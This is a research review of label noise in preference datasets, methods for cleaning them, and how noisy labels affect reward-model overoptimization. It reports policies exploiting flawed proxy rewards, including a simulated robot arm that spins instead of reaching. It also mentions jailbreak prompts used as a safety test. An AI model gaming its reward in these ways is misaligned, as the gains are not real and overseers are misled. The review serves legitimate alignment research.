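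The printed examples suggest that some high-loss pairs are mislabelled and others may not be. In one, a new cat owner asks what to buy, and the annotator preferred "What do you want to know?" to a longer answer with some advice, which looks like a mistake. In another, the preferred answer explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery and the rejected one declines to give advice. HH-RLHF asked some annotators to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, so this label may follow the annotator's instructions but contradict labels from the other group.

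Easy pairs could also help PPO for a reason unrelated to errors. A reward model trained only on pairs with a clear winner may spread its scores more widely, and Razin and colleagues found that policies learn faster under such scores. The low-loss policy might therefore have moved further from its starting point in the same number of steps. KL distances would help to check this, but Zhang and colleagues don't give them for these four policies. Training two more reward models, one on a random half and one on a half with verified labels that keeps the hard pairs, would separate the explanations better.

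In a simpler experiment, the team compared an HH-RLHF reward model with one trained after flipping 30% of the labels. On helpfulness prompts, the policies trained against them with PPO had win rates of 74.3% and 48.7%, respectively. These rates add up to 123%, so they can't come from a contest between the two policies, and each policy presumably faced a third model. The rates probably include ties, because the full set in the table above wins only 32.0% of the time but scores 75.0% if ties count as wins. If so, the policy with the original labels may be only slightly better than its opponent, although the gap of 26 points between the two policies is still large. The team also plotted gold reward during these runs, which is evidence about overoptimization rather than about the finished policies.

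### Policies trained with CRM

Zhang and colleagues then ran PPO with CRM reward models. They report better answers than with other reward models in both dialogue and summarisation, but show the win rates only in a chart. They state figures only for a DPO version, in which two policies select training pairs for each other. The scores below count a tie as half a win.

| Labels flipped | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
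|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | DPO | 86.0 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| 0% | CRM with DPO | 88.0 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
| 20% | DPO | 83.5 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| 20% | CRM with DPO | 87.5 | 78.0 | 64.5 |
| 40% | DPO | 78.5 | 76.0 | 46.5 |
| 40% | CRM with DPO | 84.5 | 77.0 | 61.0 |

CRM averages 76.3 over the nine tests, compared with 70.6 for ordinary DPO and 71.6 for rDPO, the strongest of the other methods. On summaries, CRM has an advantage only after the team flips some labels. With 40% flipped, it leads by 14.5 points.

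DPO's harmlessness score rose from 71.0 to 76.0 when 40% of the labels were wrong, which is very unlikely to reflect better data. Its wins fell from 65% to 61%, but its losses fell from 23% to 9% because far more comparisons ended in ties. GPT-4 may have judged the answers closer to the opponent's without judging them better. A score against a fixed opponent can hide such changes, so comparing the two policies directly is more informative.

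Zhang and colleagues ran such head-to-head comparisons on two sets of general prompts, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. With no labels flipped, the CRM policy beat the DPO policy on 34% of Arena-Hard prompts and lost on 28%. It won 38% and lost 21% with 20% of labels flipped, and won 51% and lost 14% with 40% flipped. On MT-Bench, CRM won 45% and lost 26% with no labels flipped, and won 61% and lost 9% with 40% flipped. Filtering therefore helped most when many labels had been artificially flipped. Its effect on the errors already in HH-RLHF was smaller and less certain.

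### Correcting for noise before GRPO

In the CleanRM experiments, Pan and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with artificially flipped labels, then ran GRPO on two 8B policies. The probability that a label was flipped depended on how a separate reward model had scored the answer. CleanRM corrects the loss with estimated error rates for each answer. The team kept 5% of the training labels clean for the methods that need verified examples.

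The table gives safety scores on three tests. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, FFT covers factual errors, unfairness and toxicity, and DAN uses "jailbreak" prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| Reward model | Uses verified labels | Qwen3 8B: HarmBench / FFT / DAN | Llama 3.1 8B: HarmBench / FFT / DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No | 0.665 / 0.287 / 0.595 | 0.522 / 0.399 / 0.463 |
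| FasTEN | Yes | 0.689 / 0.354 / 0.623 | 0.611 / 0.432 / 0.500 |
| NDX | No | 0.705 / 0.401 / 0.647 | 0.635 / 0.509 / 0.517 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.727 / 0.432 / 0.661 | 0.648 / 0.544 / 0.531 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.749 / 0.443 / 0.678 | 0.667 / 0.559 / 0.540 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.794 / 0.515 / 0.750 | 0.696 / 0.582 / 0.575 |

CleanRM raised the HarmBench score by 12.9 points on Qwen3 and 17.4 on Llama 3.1, compared with the uncorrected reward model. FasTEN, NDX and TrainRef are earlier general-purpose methods for learning from noisy labels. All six reward models rank in the same order on every test with both policies, and this order matches their ranking by R², the share of variation in the true labels that a reward model explains.

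That agreement is much tighter than the one between accuracy and PPO results in the studies of public reward models, probably because these reward models learned from the same data and differ only in how they handle errors. The target is also narrow, since the reward models learned to predict the severity of a harm and the tests measure safety. A policy could also score well on HarmBench by refusing too often. Helpfulness scores would show whether the safer policies had become less useful.

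Pan and colleagues estimate that PKU-SafeRLHF has little label noise, so their results measure how well a method recovers from errors they added, not how it performs on the data set as published. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the original labels, which would show how much of the damage CleanRM repaired. It also leaves out the policies before GRPO, so readers can't tell whether the uncorrected reward model made them safer or less safe.

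SelectiveRM leaves out the labels that disagree most with predictions for similar answers. Pan and colleagues tested it with GRPO in an earlier paper, again using PKU-SafeRLHF with added errors, but with older policies. They compared it with an uncorrected reward model and two existing methods for noisy labels, CSGN and ILDE, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answers.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B: HarmBench / FFT / DAN | Llama 2 7B: HarmBench / FFT / DAN |
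|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.727 / 0.217 / 0.658 | 0.953 / 0.784 / 0.782 |
| CSGN | 0.730 / 0.219 / 0.668 | 0.957 / 0.795 / 0.784 |
| ILDE | 0.740 / 0.255 / 0.671 | 0.958 / 0.808 / 0.786 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.745 / 0.268 / 0.684 | 0.965 / 0.820 / 0.795 |

SelectiveRM beat the uncorrected reward model on HarmBench by 1.8 points with Qwen2.5 and 1.2 with Llama 2. The same method gained much more in the CleanRM paper, by 6.2 points with Qwen3 and 12.6 with Llama 3.1. If the judge scored 400 HarmBench answers, a result near 0.73 would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the smaller HarmBench gains could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all the gains, because the order is consistent across six columns.

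The gains may differ because the two papers corrupted the labels in different ways. Llama 2 also had little room to improve, since it already scored above 0.95 on HarmBench. How much a method improves the policy depends heavily on the set-up, even when the training datasets have the same name.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare cleaning methods under one protocol. They applied each of 13 methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, then trained a Llama 3 8B policy on each cleaned and each original dataset. Unlike the GRPO studies, this comparison uses the published labels without added errors.

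The gold reward below is the average score that URM, a public reward model, gave to the policy's answers. Bold figures are higher than the result without cleaning. The reward-gap method targets the pairs with the smallest score gaps. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much a prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
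|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | **6.11** | **4.19** | **6.93** | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | **6.33** | 3.89 | **6.48** | **6.53** |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | **4.11** | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | **6.28** | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | **6.84** | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
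| Majority vote, remove | **7.29** | **4.25** | **8.48** | **6.83** |
| Majority vote, flip | **7.01** | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with most tags | **6.72** | 4.00 | **7.03** | **6.52** |
| Prompts with varied tags | **6.77** | 3.91 | **7.17** | **6.68** |
| IFD of chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | **7.11** | **6.75** |
| IFD gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

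Removing pairs by majority vote of six reward models was the only method that raised gold reward on all four datasets. Across all methods, only 22 of the 52 policies trained on cleaned data scored higher than the policy trained on the original data. On UltraFeedback, only three did, one of them by 0.005.

GPT-4o did rather poorly as a cleaner. Yeh and Li examined 50 HH-RLHF pairs that only GPT-4o had marked as unreliable and 50 that only the committee had marked. Most of these disagreements involved answers of similar quality. Yeh and Li argue that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to choose one and so keeps the pair about half the time, while the committee splits and is more likely to remove it. The voting rule makes this explanation doubtful. If six models voted independently and at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more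 of these pairs than GPT-4o. The committee may be better at finding bad pairs for some other reason.

### Removing suspect pairs or flipping them

Five of the detectors have both a removal and a flipping version, which allows 20 direct comparisons. Removal gave a higher gold reward than flipping in 16 of them. The largest difference was with the majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the suspect pairs raised gold reward from 6.32 to 8.48 and flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18.

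Yeh and Li explain that flipping a label repairs a bad pair only when the annotator recorded the wrong winner. If both answers are harmful, either label trains the policy toward a bad answer. They also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked and 50 that it had kept. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Language models usually gave generic or invented answers to these, so neither answer should have been preferred. Some marked pairs had correct labels, and flipping them added errors.

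Flipping the marked labels should beat doing nothing whenever more than half of them are wrong, provided that the prompts and answers are sound. For example, if 60 of 100 marked labels were wrong, flipping all of them would leave 40 wrong. But flipping lowered gold reward in 17 of 20 cases, so either fewer than half of the marked pairs had reversed labels, or other problems with those pairs mattered more.

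HH-RLHF is the exception. Flipping the labels that all six models rejected raised gold reward from 6.00 to 6.84, more than removing those pairs did, and flipping by majority vote raised it to 7.01. This fits the evidence that HH-RLHF contains many plain labelling mistakes. A label that all six models reject is more likely to be such a mistake than one that only four reject.

In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, flipping preference labels worked better than removing pairs only when human-verified pairs guided the choice. People agreed with only about 60% of the flips made by an older 27B Skywork model, and a 27B Skywork model from that generation is one of the six voters in PrefCleanBench. The two studies are compatible if flipping helps only when the detector is very accurate.

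Yeh and Li's account of flipping can't explain the drop on PKU-SafeRLHF, because removing pairs by unanimous vote flips nothing, yet it lowered gold reward to 3.27, almost as far as flipping did. Removal by majority vote gave the best result on this data set, even though it removes every pair that all six models reject, and others as well. Two other gold models also score the three low policies below the policy trained on uncleaned data, so an error by URM is unlikely. The cause could be an unstable training run or a mistake in preparing the data. Policies trained on these harmful prompts may also tend to end up either mostly refusing or mostly complying, depending on small changes in the data.

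### Why a win-tie rate above one half means little

Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the answer from the policy trained after cleaning to be at least as good as the original policy's. Cleaning looks far more successful by this measure, with 45 of the 52 policies above 0.5, but gold reward fell for 24 of those 45.

The rate counts every tie in favour of the cleaned policy. If two equally good policies tie on a fraction *t* of prompts and split the rest evenly, the win-tie rate is

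(1 − *t*) / 2 + *t* = (1 + *t*) / 2

If 30% of prompts ended in ties, equal policies would score 0.65, and only 19 of the 52 policies exceed that. Ties are likely because GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10, but Yeh and Li don't report how many there were, so the break-even point is unknown. Reporting wins and losses separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

These cases show how far the measures can diverge. CPO is a relative of DPO that Yeh and Li tested in a further experiment.

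| Cleaned policy | Win-tie rate | Gold reward, original | Gold reward, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap, remove (UltraFeedback) | 0.680 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Majority vote, flip (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.550 | 6.32 | 3.18 |
| Majority vote, remove (HelpSteer2, trained with CPO) | 0.705 | 6.92 | 4.31 |

Ties may not explain all of the difference, because GPT-4o and URM may value different things. The judge's instructions include level of detail as a criterion, which could favour longer answers. Yeh and Li also used only 200 prompts per comparison, so a rate of 0.65 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.72, and most differences between methods fall inside it. They report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judgement, but they checked only 50 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, for a single cleaning method.

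### What changed besides the labels

Cleaning affected both stages of each policy's training. Yeh and Li first fine-tuned the base model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO. Removing a pair therefore also removes its chosen answer from the fine-tuning examples, and flipping a pair replaces that answer with the formerly rejected one. A gain might come entirely from imitating better answers, not from better comparisons. Starting DPO from the same fine-tuned model for every policy would isolate the effect of cleaning on DPO.

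Removal also shortens training, because every policy makes one pass through its data. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags cuts DPO from about 2,500 updates to 94 if each prompt contributes one pair. Gold reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72, a larger gain than removal by reward gap gave. The tags may pick out useful prompts, but the policy trained on the full set may also have been worse because it trained for longer. Training on a random sample of 6,000 pairs would separate these explanations, but the benchmark has no random-removal control for any method.

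The tag method also did well when Yeh and Li repeated the comparison with DPO and seven other training methods on the four data sets. Selection by number of tags gave higher gold reward than no cleaning in 25 of the 32 cases, and removal by majority vote did so in 30. The gains from majority voting were also often larger. But selection by tags ignores the labels and still improved most policies, so only part of the gain from majority voting can safely be credited to correcting labels. One of the largest gains from majority voting also looks like an outlier. With a training method called ORPO, gold reward on UltraFeedback rose by 2.47, while the other seven methods gained at most 0.34 on that set.

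For the reward-gap and IFD methods, Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. Picking the best of four noisy results favours these methods over those that had one attempt. The criterion for "best" also varied between datasets. The main results for removal by reward gap use 20% on both UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, removing 20% gave the highest win-tie rate but not the highest gold reward, while on PKU-SafeRLHF it gave the highest gold reward but not the highest win-tie rate.

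Across the two removal methods and four data sets that Yeh and Li tested, removing 10% of the data gave the best gold reward in four of eight cases, and removing 20 or 30% did so in only three. These results don't support their conclusion that removing 20 to 30% works best, a range close to the share of noise others have estimated for HH-RLHF.

In the same experiment, removing 10% of HelpSteer2 by reward gap lowered gold reward from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing 20% gave 6.53. It is hard to see why removing the second tenth would undo the harm of removing the first, so much of that swing may be chance. The swing can therefore serve as a rough measure of noise. The majority vote's gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.29 and 2.16) are larger than the swing, but its gains on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback (0.33 and 0.14) are much smaller.

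### Whether the gold model is independent of the voters

The comparison would unfairly favor the policy trained on committee-cleaned data if the gold model's preferences were similar to the committee's. The six voters are INF-ORM 70B, LDL-Reward 27B, QRM 27B, Skywork 27B, GRM 3B and ArmoRM 8B. The gold model, URM, isn't among them, and Yeh and Li call it a held-out model. But it could still have been trained on some of the same data as the voters, since many of the top models on RewardBench share training data.

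The voting models aren't fully independent of one another either. ArmoRM chose the preferred response in most of the Skywork training pairs, so the Skywork model partly learned ArmoRM's preferences, yet their votes are counted as independent.

Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other gold models, both linked to the committee. One is an 8B QRM model from the same developer and family as one of the committee's models. The other is OffsetBias, whose developers also made some of the data in the Skywork training set. The table compares no cleaning with removal by majority vote. The three gold models use different scales, and higher is better on all of them.

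| Data set | URM | QRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 → 7.29 | 0.656 → 0.707 | −4.96 → −4.65 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 → 4.25 | 0.563 → 0.560 | −4.71 → −4.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 → 8.48 | 0.670 → 0.748 | −6.42 → −5.54 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 → 6.83 | 0.730 → 0.746 | −3.89 → −3.65 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the cleaned policy. The exception is UltraFeedback under QRM, where none of the 13 methods beats the original data. If the family connection had any effect, it should have helped the majority vote, so that result counts more strongly against the claimed gain on UltraFeedback. In the paper's checklist, Yeh and Li cite these extra gold models as evidence of statistical significance. Comparing their scores tests whether judges agree about a given policy, but not whether a second training run would produce a similar one.

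Tests with other base models come closer to repeated runs. Besides Llama 3 8B, Yeh and Li trained Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with DPO. Removal by majority vote raised gold reward for all four of these models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. It raised gold reward for two of them on UltraFeedback and for only one on HelpSteer2, by 0.004. Win-tie rates were above 0.58 in every case, including the five where gold reward fell.

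The repeated gain on HH-RLHF is expected, because many of that data set's labels are wrong. The gain on PKU-SafeRLHF is equally consistent but harder to attribute to label errors, because an estimated less than 2% of that set is mislabelled. That estimate comes from ratings of single answers and may miss problems in the pairs. But the committee may also be removing pairs whose labels are correct but disagree with public reward models. Training on the rest would move the policy towards answers those models score highly, and a related gold model would score this as better quality. Asking people to compare the two PKU-SafeRLHF policies would help to settle the question.

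## How overoptimization is measured and what added label noise does to it

Measuring how gold reward rises and then falls takes many measurements, and paying people to compare answers at every stage is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. Later experiments on label noise use the same set-up.

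### A gold model, a proxy and a distance

The team's gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

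The gold model defines true quality here, so none of its labels is wrong. Gold reward still rose and then fell, which means perfect labels don't prevent overoptimization. Cleaning can remove at most the overoptimization that label errors add.

The horizontal axis of these plots is d, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n, the KL distance follows from n alone. Rank every answer the policy might give by its percentile u under the proxy. Picking the best of n samples multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by nu^(n−1). The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the picked answers. The average of log u for the best of n samples is −1/n, so

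KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so KL distance is measured in nats. Sampling 16 answers gives a KL distance of 1.8 nats, sampling 1,000 gives 5.9, and sampling 60,000 gives 10.0. Under PPO, the team had to estimate KL distance from the policy's outputs. Without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

PPO takes far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to reach the point where gold reward starts to fall. Values of d can therefore be compared only between runs that use the same method. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance.

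### The fitted curves and their peaks

With gold reward set to zero at the start, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it on a run with n up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting point, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

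The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where gold reward is a²/4b. (One caption in the paper calls a/2b the maximum gold score, but it is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives a gold reward of b × d* at the peak. The reward falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times d*.

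The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in that ratio move it a long way. The next table uses invented values and assumes that proxy reward rises in a straight line as a × d, which makes the gap between proxy and gold reward b × d × log d. The real proxy curves were only roughly straight, and the team found no formula that fitted them well.

| Reward model | a | b | Peak at d | Gold reward at peak | Proxy–gold gap at d = 20 |
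|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 18.0 |
| Lower b | 1.0 | 0.25 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Higher a | 1.2 | 0.30 | 20.1 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Both 50% higher | 1.5 | 0.45 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 27.0 |

Overoptimization is delayed if gold reward peaks at a larger d, and reduced if the gap between proxy and gold reward is smaller at the same d. Lowering b from 0.30 to 0.25 does both. Raising a alone delays the peak but leaves the gap unchanged. Raising both constants by half increases gold reward at every distance before the gain is lost, so a judge comparing two policies at any one of those distances would prefer the new one. But the peak stays at 10.3 and the gap widens, so overoptimization is neither delayed nor reduced. A higher peak alone is therefore not enough to show that a treatment has made a reward model harder to overoptimize.

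Measuring the gap between proxy and gold scores also requires putting both on a common scale. Random label flips compress a reward model's scores, so a proxy trained on noisy labels may show a small gap simply because its scores are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton rescaled every proxy after training, using the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set. Compressed scores also make a fixed KL penalty relatively stronger, so runs with clean and noisy proxies are best compared at equal KL divergence from the initial policy rather than after an equal number of steps.

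### What moves the peak

Gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, the team could fit all proxy sizes with the same a, varying only b. More training pairs also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b followed no simple law as the data grew. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 pairs gave much higher gold reward. A filter that removes good pairs along with bad ones therefore loses data that helps reduce overoptimization.

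Policy size mattered less. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost equal for both. So if the peak moves after cleaning, the reward model is a more likely cause than small differences between policies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton read a and b as traces of two kinds of error. One is noise in the scores. Under the assumption of independent, normally distributed noise that Wen and colleagues also used, the share of the proxy gain that is real depends only on two variances:

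share = variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. If cleaning halved the noise variance, two thirds would be real. In both cases, gold reward keeps rising as long as proxy reward does, so this kind of noise slows the policy's improvement but never reverses it.

They attribute the fall mainly to the other kind, failure on unfamiliar answers, and connect it with b. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule that longer is better no longer holds. Correct labels on the original pairs support this faulty rule as strongly as noisy labels do.

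On this account, correcting random label errors should mostly raise a. That could move the peak outward, as the table shows, but it wouldn't fix the failure that causes the fall. However, the account is an interpretation of fitted curves, and label errors might also make a reward model generalise worse, which would raise b.

Other teams have found the same general rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces it under PPO with OPT models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits those win rates about equally well. DPO has no separate proxy reward, so such curves can show a delay in overoptimization but not the gap between proxy and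 gold reward.

### Noisy labels in AlpacaFarm

An early sign that noisy labels worsen overoptimization came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator of human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* compared three sources of labels for 10,000 instructions: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices the team flipped 25% of the time. The team trained reward models on each source, starting from LLaMA 7B, then optimised against them with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers.

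With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. With the GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall. The team measured each source's inconsistency as the rate at which one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others. This rate was 0.35 for the crowdworkers, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4.

That ordering fits the idea that inconsistent labels cause overoptimization, but the three conditions differ in more than consistency. Each label source, without the added flips, also judged the policies trained on its labels, so GPT-4 rated policies trained on GPT-4's preferences. If those policies had learned to exploit GPT-4's biases, GPT-4 might not have given them lower ratings. An ablation with the simulated annotators gives more direct evidence: overoptimization was strongest with both the flips and the 13 annotators,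 and it also seemed to appear with the flips alone.

The horizontal axis in these plots is the reward model's score, not d, and noise changes the scale of that score. The plots therefore show whether win rates fell, but not how far the peak moved.

In a small test with human judges, PPO policies trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, about the same as the 44% for the model from which PPO started. Training on GPT-4's labels raised the rate to 50%, and training on crowdworkers' labels raised it to 55%, even though the crowdworkers' labels were far less consistent. The source of the labels can evidently matter more than their consistency. A cleaning method that makes human labels more consistent by moving them toward a model's could therefore lose some of the advantage of using human labels.

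### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) came closest to a controlled test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the 2022 set-up with small public models: a 1.4B Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7B gold reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the team made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. They optimised with best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats) and with 3,000 steps of PPO.

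Under best-of-n, the team trying to reproduce the 2022 curves found overoptimization hard to observe within 8.4 nats with clean labels, so they used noisy labels to make it visible. The flipped labels seem to have either moved the decline below 8.4 nats or made it steeper. It is uncertain which, because the experiment would not have shown a decline beyond 8.4 nats with clean labels.

The paper mainly tests a remedy that leaves the labels unchanged. The team trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Under best-of-n, the lowest score and the penalised average prevented overoptimization with or without flipped labels, while the plain average allowed it only when labels were flipped. Under PPO, the lowest score and the penalised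 average reduced overoptimization, and prevented it when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

The ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models on clean labels, and about 75% more on noisy ones. These percentages depend on how much reward the single models gained, so they don't show that noise more than doubled the damage. For example, if single models gained 1.0 on clean labels and 0.4 on noisy ones, an ensemble that added 0.3 in both cases would show improvements of 30% and 75%. The difference between clean and noisy labels was smaller in best-of-n win rates, where the penalised average beat single models on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones.

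All five models in the ensemble learned from the same wrong labels, but their scores disagreed more than those of models trained on clean labels, and penalising the disagreement stopped the decline. This suggests that much of the harm from the flips comes from errors that differ between training runs, because disagreement would not reveal a systematic error that all five models had learned.

Reward models can differ in how much they overoptimize even when they are all trained on clean labels. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained this way, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A single run on cleaned data and a single run on the original data could therefore differ in overoptimization by chance. Coste and colleagues averaged their single-model results over five reward models for each kind of label, and a test of cleaning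 would need similar averaging.

A modest drop in accuracy, like many of those Shen and colleagues measured, could therefore easily hide the change that flipping 25% of the labels made here.

### Labels drawn from a preference model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the experiment to study how much optimization a given number of preference pairs can support. They used a 70B Nemotron reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters as proxies. The largest training set had 300,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts. For testing, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts.

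In their theory, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from any policy within a KL distance of K, trained on M comparisons, is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Once K passes the logarithm of the usable data, further optimization can't raise the bound, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

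To add noise, the team used the Bradley-Terry model to draw each label at random from the gold scores. The worse answer wins 48% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1 and 2% of the time when they differ by 4. Overall, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same upper bound holds in the theory with these noisy labels, although a policy may need more data to come near it.

The experiments tested whether the highest gold reward grows with √log M. The table gives R² for that fit, where 1 is perfect. Tilting reweights the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy scores and approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

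| Proxy | Method | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6B | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7B | Tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The trend still held with added label noise, but the fit was looser. For the 0.6B proxy, a formula using log M instead of √M fitted the noisy results slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team suspects that noise takes more data to average out.

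R² measures how closely the points follow a curve of a given shape, so the fit could be good even if noisy labels made the curve much lower. Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy reward with and without added noise at four data sizes, but they don't estimate how far noise lowered or moved the peaks. Each proxy's score is also in units of its own standard deviation, so the plots don't show whether the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Neither method updates a policy's weights, so the results leave out the drift toward unfamiliar answers that occurs during PPO.

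The 33.6% also differs from an ordinary error rate because the Bradley-Terry loss assumes that labels will sometimes favor the worse answer in a close comparison. Over many similar pairs, the reward model learns from how often this happens how close the comparison is. A perfect filter that replaced every such label with the noiseless one would remove that information and push the reward model toward overconfidence.

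### High accuracy, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied why noise can ruin a policy without lowering test accuracy. They trained small networks on comparisons between recordings of a simulated robot arm, then used reinforcement learning to train the arm to maximise the learned reward.

Results were poor even when the labels came from the true reward. A robot arm trained on a reaching task with a reward model that ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly learned to fold itself up and spin. It succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward. In the reward model's training data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and spinning produced speeds that were absent from that data. In a feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached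 from the front, so the reward model learned to give higher reward for moving the spoon further back, even behind the patient's head.

The team then tried four kinds of imperfect annotator. One flipped 10% of labels at random, another chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a third gave less weight to early parts of a recording, and the last skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high while the trained policies became much worse. Accuracy with the Bradley-Terry annotator and the one that skipped bad pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels.

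To find where label noise made the learned rewards worse, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a given set of situations. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels in situations from the preference data, but further from it in situations the robot reached during reinforcement learning. The policies trained with Bradley-Terry noise also moved further from the preference data.

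So noise can worsen the part of a reward model that held-out pairs don't test, which is evidence against the view that random errors affect only the speed of improvement. However, these networks had two hidden layers and a handful of physical inputs, and language models start with much more prior knowledge. The team also evaluated policies after a fixed amount of training, so the results show worse final behaviour but don't show an earlier peak in performance.

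### From added noise to cleaning

All these experiments start with good labels and make them worse. Cleaning labels that were bad from the start can fall well short of reversing the damage.

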